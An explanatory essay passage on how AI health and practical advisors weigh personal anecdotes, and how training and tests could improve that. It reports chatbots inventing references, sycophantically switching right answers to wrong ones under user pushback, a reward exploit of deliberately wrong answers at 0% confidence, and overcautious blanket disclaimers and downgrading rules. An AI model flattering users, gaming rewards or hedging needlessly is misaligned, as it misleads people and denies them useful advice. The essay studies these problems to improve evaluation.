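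The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, as the researchers note, because they designed their questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. They also defined "problematic" broadly, to include any answer that could plausibly lead someone to a potentially ineffective treatment if followed without professional guidance. An answer that suggests trying magnesium for a month might be rated problematic. Raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. That is a fair criticism of an answer about vaccines, but it is harder to apply when research hasn't settled the question.

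Other studies found fewer problems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that used questions from patients seeking medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading information, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, and no answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. The models had improved by then, but the questions may also have been easier than leading questions about diets and stem cells.

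Some chatbots still invented references in the rosacea study. The share of made-up references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. When evidence is thin, an invented study is worse than none because it makes a guess look like a finding and leaves the user no reason to ask people who have tried the remedy.

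### Does the user's own story change the answer?

When someone tells an AI advisor that magnesium cured their insomnia, they give it a little evidence and hint at the answer they'd like. A good advisor would respond only to the evidence. Responding to the hint is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked models factual questions and added that the user thought a certain wrong answer was right but wasn't sure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, argued with three models after they had answered questions about mathematics and medicine. In 15% of cases the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in 44% it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Rebuttals that included a citation caused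 the most changes from right to wrong, so text that only looks like research can also mislead a model.

These models are out of date, and neither study used personal stories. Both used questions with known answers, so any move towards a wrong suggestion was a mistake, but some movement is correct when evidence is thin. An advisor that stays at 50% after hearing the magnesium story has dismissed a little evidence and one that jumps to 90% has gone much too far, but neither study can distinguish between these errors.

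The way people write can also affect whether a model dismisses their symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or dramatic language. GPT-4 and three other models were then 7% to 9% more likely to advise people to manage the problem at home. The models also made more mistakes about women than about men, even when the researchers removed explicit references to gender. Extra spaces don't show how ill someone is, so this is over-dismissal, and it is likely to most affect people who find writing difficult.

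Researchers can change a patient's gender in a record and run a model again to see whether it responds differently, a test that is hard to do with a doctor. Sam Rickman ran this test on models in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using the records of 617 people receiving social care in London. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so the bias is avoidable.

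In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. For patients described as belonging to certain LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. A patient who came in with a physical complaint could easily feel disbelieved.

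### Google's "What People Suggest"

In March 2025, Google launched "What People Suggest", a search feature that showed people other patients' experiences, on phones in the United States. It used AI to sort online discussions into themes, with links to the original posts. TechSpot lists Reddit, Quora and X among the sources. Google explained in *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* that people use its search engine to find reliable information from experts but also value hearing from others with similar experiences. Its example was someone with arthritis who wants to know how other people with the condition exercise.

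The method suits that example well because people with arthritis know which exercises they managed to keep up and which hurt, and a reader can use several suggestions without knowing how common each is. It works much less well for other questions, such as whether a supplement relieves arthritis, because the most common theme may only reflect who chooses to post.

News of the feature's removal came in March 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* (2026), a Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the removal was part of a "broader simplification" of the results page and was unrelated to the feature's quality or safety. The Guardian also reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Google had removed it after a trial run.

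eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) argues that the feature put advice from ordinary internet users into a tidy, authoritative format, inside a product that many people rely on for medical information. Readers could mistake anecdotes for sound medical advice. The headline suggests that this criticism led Google to remove the feature, but the article offers no direct evidence of that. Google's denial doesn't settle the matter, since the company would probably have denied it either way.

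The removal also came soon after complaints about AI Overviews, the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. One summary had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what experts recommend. Google disputed parts of the reporting but stopped showing the summaries for some health searches, including ones about liver tests. AI Overviews draw on the wider web, so removing a separate panel of patients' experiences does not prevent that kind of error.

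Two months later, Google brought personal experience back in another form. Its *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced that for many searches, AI answers would include a preview of perspectives from online discussions, social media and other firsthand sources, with the writer's name, handle or community. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) reports that the previews are sometimes labelled "Expert Advice" and sometimes have other labels, such as "Community Perspectives". MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* criticises Google for not making clear how it decides who counts as an expert.

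The label "Expert Advice" fits some posts much better than others. A parent who has taken small children to a museum a dozen times may well be an expert on how to do it, but someone who took a supplement for a month isn't an expert on whether it works. A label such as "What some people with arthritis say they do" would be more accurate.

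## How better weighing could be trained and tested

How an AI advisor weighs lived experience depends on what its developer asks for, what its training rewards, and what gets tested. Developers ask models to be honest about uncertainty, but some common training methods reward the opposite, and no standard test measures whether a model gives a personal report the right weight.

### What developers ask for

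In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduced *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that the company uses to train Claude. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They call deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

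This would let Claude say that the CDC's revised page on autism is misleading. But an official statement is usually still evidence, so Claude shouldn't side with people just because they distrust officials.

The constitution also discusses questions asked within a practice. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes clear that it isn't vouching for tarot. Askell and Carlsmith want more care with alternative medicine, mainly because people could come to harm. If someone asks what herbalists use valerian for, Claude could just answer, but it should say more if the person seems to be replacing a prescribed medicine with it.

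OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. This version has five core values, including honesty and human agency. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

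An update in August had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, "How long should I keep taking magnesium, now that it's cured my insomnia?" assumes without support that magnesium was the cure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can therefore ask for only the case in favour of magnesium, but a hopeful tone in the question shouldn't change the answer.

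All this requires a model to report its beliefs honestly but doesn't settle what it should believe. The constitution's honesty section doesn't mention anecdotes or common practice, and none of OpenAI's five values determines how much they should count. Given the same story from a friend about magnesium, one model could honestly report a probability of 52% and another 80%.

Worked examples could narrow that gap if they covered hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. A more useful example would involve a cream that showed no clear benefit in one small trial, although three people with long-standing eczema say it cleared their skin within days.

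Models also don't fully follow these documents, as both companies acknowledge. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules, using each developer's model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models and documents are now old, and the three sets of rules differed in difficulty, so the ranking means little. A model that judges its own answers may also miss its own mistakes.

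### What human ratings reward

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it on examples of good answers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's description of these steps. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Many of the ratings come from people or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

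Raters can reward accuracy only if they can recognise it. Suppose they compare a confident answer that magnesium will fix someone's sleep with a better one that it might help a little. Raters who know the research choose the confident answer 10% of the time. The others judge by tone and choose it 60% of the time. If one rater in five knows the research, the two answers tie:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

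With fewer knowledgeable raters, training rewards the overconfident answer. When evidence is thin, there may be hardly any.

Real ratings show both problems. Sharma and colleagues, whose sycophancy tests were discussed earlier, also analysed which of two answers people preferred, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, found that models trained to predict human preferences tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

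In a 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its training rewards. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have tried the advice. Asking them a month later would help with some questions, such as whether a recipe worked, but much less with insomnia, which often improves on its own.

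### Marking answers against experts' criteria

One remedy is to have experts write what a good answer should contain. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32%, and its later o3 scored 60%.

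Some of the conversations test how models respond to uncertainty. Doctors sorted these into cases where the model could reduce the uncertainty by asking a question, cases where it couldn't, and cases with little uncertainty. A model can therefore lose marks for hedging when the answer is clear. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, so it is less relevant to the public's questions.

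Developers can also use such criteria as training rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, found that this improved HealthBench scores by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall rating. This shows that models can learn to meet the criteria, so choosing the right criteria matters a lot.

An imaginary set for the magnesium question shows how much one criterion can matter:

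| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that magnesium may help slightly | +5 |
| Explains that sleep often improves anyway | +4 |
| Mentions the risk for people with kidney disease | +3 |
| Claims that there is no evidence | −6 |

An answer that includes the points about natural improvement and kidney disease, but claims there is no evidence, gets 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 point out of 12, or 8%. Without the last criterion, it would get 58%. Criteria that penalise only over-trust in experience would train a model to dismiss it.

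Experts can also share a mistake. In 2018, a doctor following the official guidance on antidepressants could have marked down an answer for saying that withdrawal may last for months. People who have stopped taking the drugs should help write the grading criteria on what stopping is like, and people who know how to compare groups should write the criteria on how common the symptoms are.

The exact wording of grading criteria matters too. One OpenAI rule in Ahmed and colleagues' test required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. AI judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. A criterion such as "recommends caution when there are no trials" could similarly penalise a good answer about freeing a stuck jar lid.

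### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Another approach is to score a model's stated probabilities against what turns out to be true, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Lower scores are better. An advisor that gives a claim an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an advisor expects its best score when it states the probability it actually believes. If a claim has a true probability q and the advisor says p, the expected score is:

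q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The advisor can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this idea for training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model answered a question and stated its confidence, and received this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

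Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is necessary because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could get full marks by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

On one set of factual questions, ordinary training that rewarded only right answers left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut this gap to about 3 points, and the share of right answers stayed almost the same. Calibration also improved, though by less, on kinds of questions the training hadn't included.

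Those questions had known answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) is closer to the problem of thin evidence because it trained a model on prediction-market questions and rewarded it according to what later happened. The model became about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. Developers could train a model the same way on untested remedies, but only on the few that someone eventually tests.

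### Why general caution isn't enough

Suppose 40% of a set of claims are true. These five advisors would get very different scores:

| Probability the advisor gives | Brier score | True claim rated above false one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to every claim | 0.49 | Never |
| 10% to every claim | 0.33 | Never |
| 40% to every claim | 0.24 | Never |
| 30% to true claims, 10% to false ones | 0.20 | Always |
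| 80% to true claims, 20% to false ones | 0.04 | Always |

For example, the advisor that always says 10% scores 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33.

An advisor could halve its score from 0.49 to 0.24 by lowering its confidence in every claim to 40%, without learning anything about which claims are true. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the claims are true, but it wouldn't help someone choose between two remedies. The underconfident advisor in the fourth row would be much more useful, because it always gives true claims a higher probability than false ones.

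A test should report discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, separately from the Brier score. General caution doesn't give an advisor discernment. If an advisor adds "evidence is limited, so talk to a professional" to every answer, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely to appear whether or not the remedy works.

*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) provides an example of excessive caution. The researchers collected 16 sets of AI research papers and 96 conclusions. People checked how well the papers supported each conclusion, and rated 61 as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported. The researchers then built a system in which a language model extracted the evidence and fixed rules graded it.

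The rules downgraded 59 of the 61 moderately supported conclusions and rated most of the weak ones as having insufficient evidence. They matched the human label on only 3 of the 96 conclusions, while answering "moderate" every time would have matched 61.

The rules often penalized a conclusion for lacking evidence it didn't need. If a method did well on a particular test and the conclusion claimed only that, the system could still penalize the conclusion because nobody had tried the method in practice. An advisor makes the same mistake if it doubts a baker's method for one kind of dough because nobody has tested it on other kinds.

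Giving models more ways to express doubt also had a large effect. Three models first chose between "moderate" and "weak", then chose again with "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" added. Their average agreement with the human labels fell from 0.53 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this fall may be an artefact, because the human labels included only the first two options, so "uncertain" always counted as wrong. When Fu and colleagues counted both extra options as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best result was 0.65, up from 0.56 with two options. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash showed no such gain.

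CalBrief measures whether a conclusion fits a set of papers, and judging that fit is a useful skill for an advisor. It doesn't measure whether the conclusion is true, and its papers don't include anyone's personal experience. It is also small, and a second person checked only 12 of the strength ratings.

### Training on reasons

Developers can also teach a model why an answer is good. Askell and Carlsmith argue that values taught with explanations usually carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules. They worry that if developers teach a model to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't suit the person, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person.

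A rule for personal reports might be "treat anecdotes as weak evidence". An explanation would be that a friend's report that magnesium helped them sleep is weak evidence because people often sleep better anyway, while a carpenter's report about glue can be strong evidence because a bad joint soon fails. A model that had learned this reasoning could apply it to a question about pruning roses, even if its training never mentioned gardening.

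In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested a similar idea on ethical behaviour by training older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own, even though that situation was very different from the training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases resembling the test improved the models' results on that test but not in separate audits.

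This is encouraging, but the researchers measured misbehaviour, not how models weigh evidence. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. If most training examples of mistaken experience involve parents, as with facilitated communication and vaccines, a model could learn to distrust parents. It would then get those examples right but wrongly dismiss a mother who says her baby has become unusually sleepy. OpenAI also notes that calibrated uncertainty may need different training methods from other behaviour. Developers could sensibly explain the reasons to the model, reward accurate probabilities, and then test it on subjects left out of training.

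### A test using settled questions

A good test would use claims that once rested mainly on experience and that research has since settled. It should include claims that held up and claims that failed, and it shouldn't come only from medicine:

| Claim | Main support at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| A COVID-19 vaccine can delay a period | People's own reports | Probably true, but the delay is small |
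| Growing beans enriches the soil | Farmers' practice | True; bacteria in the roots capture nitrogen |
| Phone signals cause headaches within minutes | People's own reports | Failed in blinded tests |
| Searing meat seals in its juices | Cooks' practice | False; seared meat still loses juice |

The claims need precise wording, because vague ones would let the person writing the test decide who was right. For example, "the vaccine can delay periods" is probably true, but "the vaccine delays periods by more than two days on average" is false.

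For each claim, the advisor would get a file limited to what people knew by a certain date: the reports, how they were collected, any studies, and any plausible mechanism. The file on menstrual periods might stop in June 2021. The advisor would then state a probability that the claim is true and write an answer to a user who asks about it.

The test would need several hundred claims. If a perfectly calibrated advisor gives 50 claims a probability of 80%, the share that turns out to be true will still vary by chance between about 69% and 91%. With 500 claims, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

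### Changing only the source or the teller

Prompts that differ in only one detail can show what an advisor is responding to. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 30 runners try a new training plan and which continue as before. One prompt attributes this trial to a university and another to a running club, with identical methods and results. The university may have kept better records, so the advisor can reasonably trust its result slightly more. Trusting it much more would suggest that the advisor is judging the trial by who ran it and ignoring the coin toss.

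Other versions would change only the person asking. The model's estimate of the probability that a remedy works shouldn't depend on the person's gender, spelling mistakes or obvious hope that it will. Earlier studies found that such details can change a model's medical advice, but they didn't measure how much its probability estimates changed. The test shouldn't require identical treatment of everyone, though, because some personal details are evidence. For example, a baker's report on dough deserves more weight than a beginner's.

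Researchers can also add a report to the file and measure how much the advisor's probability changes. Dividing the odds afterwards by the odds before gives the likelihood ratio that the advisor implicitly used. The right ratio for the magnesium story was at most 1.6. For comparison, suppose a carpenter has made six joints with a new glue, and all of them have held. If each joint would hold 99% of the time with a good glue and 70% of the time with a bad one, the right ratio is:

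(0.99 / 0.70)⁶ ≈ 8

An advisor that starts at 50% on both questions should end up at no more than 62% for magnesium and at about 89% for the glue. Here are three possible advisors:

| Advisor | Magnesium after the story | Ratio used | Glue after the report | Ratio used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 52% | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| Credulous | 80% | 4.0 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Discerning | 60% | 1.5 | 88% | 7.3 |

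The credulous advisor trusts the magnesium story too much and the carpenter too little. If a test reported only the advisor's average trust in personal reports, these errors could cancel out and the advisor could look fine. Researchers can use the method only where they can estimate the right ratio, so it suits only part of the test.

### Scoring belief, wording and advice separately

A test should separately score whether an AI advisor's beliefs are correct, how well it expresses them, and whether its advice is good, because an advisor can do well on one of these and badly on another.

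For belief, researchers would report the Brier score and how often the advisor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one.

Testers could check the advisor's wording by showing its written answer to readers and asking what probability it conveys. Suppose the advisor estimates that a remedy has a 35% chance of working but writes that there is "no evidence" for it, and readers take that to mean about 10%. The advisor has misled them by 25 percentage points. Words such as "might" mean different things to different people, so the test should use many readers and report how much they disagree. Testers should also check that every study cited in the answer exists.

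For advice, the test would specify the possible benefits and harms and apply the earlier rule, p·B > q·H + C. An advisor that gives a cheap, safe supplement a 30% chance of working should usually suggest trying it. Advice should be marked on what the advisor could have known, even though probabilities have to be marked on what turned out to be true. Suggesting the supplement was still good advice if it later proves useless, and a lucky outcome doesn't make it wise to have told someone to stop their anti-seizure medicine.

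A single score would confuse what the advisor believes, says and recommends. In the epilepsy example, the advisor should believe that the tablets may well cause the fog, say so, and still advise against stopping them suddenly. A judge who looks only at the advice might conclude that the advisor had dismissed the person's experience.

### Models that already know the answer

A current model's training data probably covers phone signals and vaccines, so if it gives the right probability, it may have memorized the result. Telling it to answer as if it were 2021 doesn't remove that information, and disguising the names may not work for famous cases. Researchers could test the model on each claim without the file and remove claims whose results it has memorized, but its answers might not show everything it has memorized. They could also use older models whose training data ends before the result,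 though this wouldn't test the models people use now.

The best solution is to use trials that haven't reported their results yet. Public registries list such trials and what each will measure. Researchers could turn off an advisor's web search, record its predictions, and wait for the results.

They would need to ask about the trial's result as well as the treatment, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Suppose an advisor thinks a treatment has a 60% chance of working, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it does. A useless treatment would still produce a significant benefit by chance about 2.5% of the time. The advisor should therefore predict a positive result with a probability of:

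0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 49%

If it predicts 60%, it has forgotten that trials can fail to detect things.

Trials often take years, and by then the model may be obsolete. Questions about a craft can be tested much faster. A group of bakers could write down 50 untested beliefs about dough, an advisor could estimate the probability that each is true, and the bakers could test them in split batches over the following weeks. The results couldn't be in the advisor's training data because they wouldn't exist yet.

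### Choosing cases fairly

People remember dramatic cases, such as patients who were right about long COVID or helpers who were wrong about facilitated communication. A test built from these cases would reveal little about ordinary claims.

The share of true claims in the training data also affects what a model learns. Suppose 40% of training claims are true, but only 10% of the untested remedies people ask about work. An advisor that learned to predict 40% would have an expected Brier score of (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on those remedies, twice the 0.09 it would get by predicting 10%. The mixture of claims is therefore important even if every label is correct.

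To avoid choosing cases by their outcome, researchers could start from old lists of open questions. The James Lind Alliance in the UK brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on questions that research hasn't answered. A team could take a random sample of questions from the Alliance's older lists and include in the test every one that researchers have since settled. This wouldn't remove all the bias, because researchers are more likely to study promising or profitable treatments. The team should publish the share of sampled questions that remains unsettled, so that nobody mistakes the test for a fair sample of everything people ask.

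Developers who train a model on some of these claims should test it on claims about different subjects. For example, they could train on medicine and test on cooking and childcare. A model that improved only on medicine might have learned which remedies work without getting better at weighing experience.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Nobody can use a Brier score to grade advice on a question like "Should I leave my job to become a gardener?", because the answer depends partly on what the person values and nobody will ever see how the other choice would have gone. Leaving such questions out of training and testing would neglect much of what people ask AI advisors, but inventing right answers to them would be worse.

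Researchers can check some parts of an advisor's answer against outcomes. For example, the advisor can predict how many gardeners in a certain town will still be in business after two years. For the rest, researchers could ask gardeners who stayed in business, gardeners who gave up and people who decided not to try whether the answer describes their experience fairly. If only the successful gardeners recognise their experience in it, the answer has probably left something out.

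Researchers could also change only what the user values. If one user cares most about working outdoors and another about a steady income, the advisor might reasonably recommend different choices, but its estimate of how likely the business is to fail should be the same for both.
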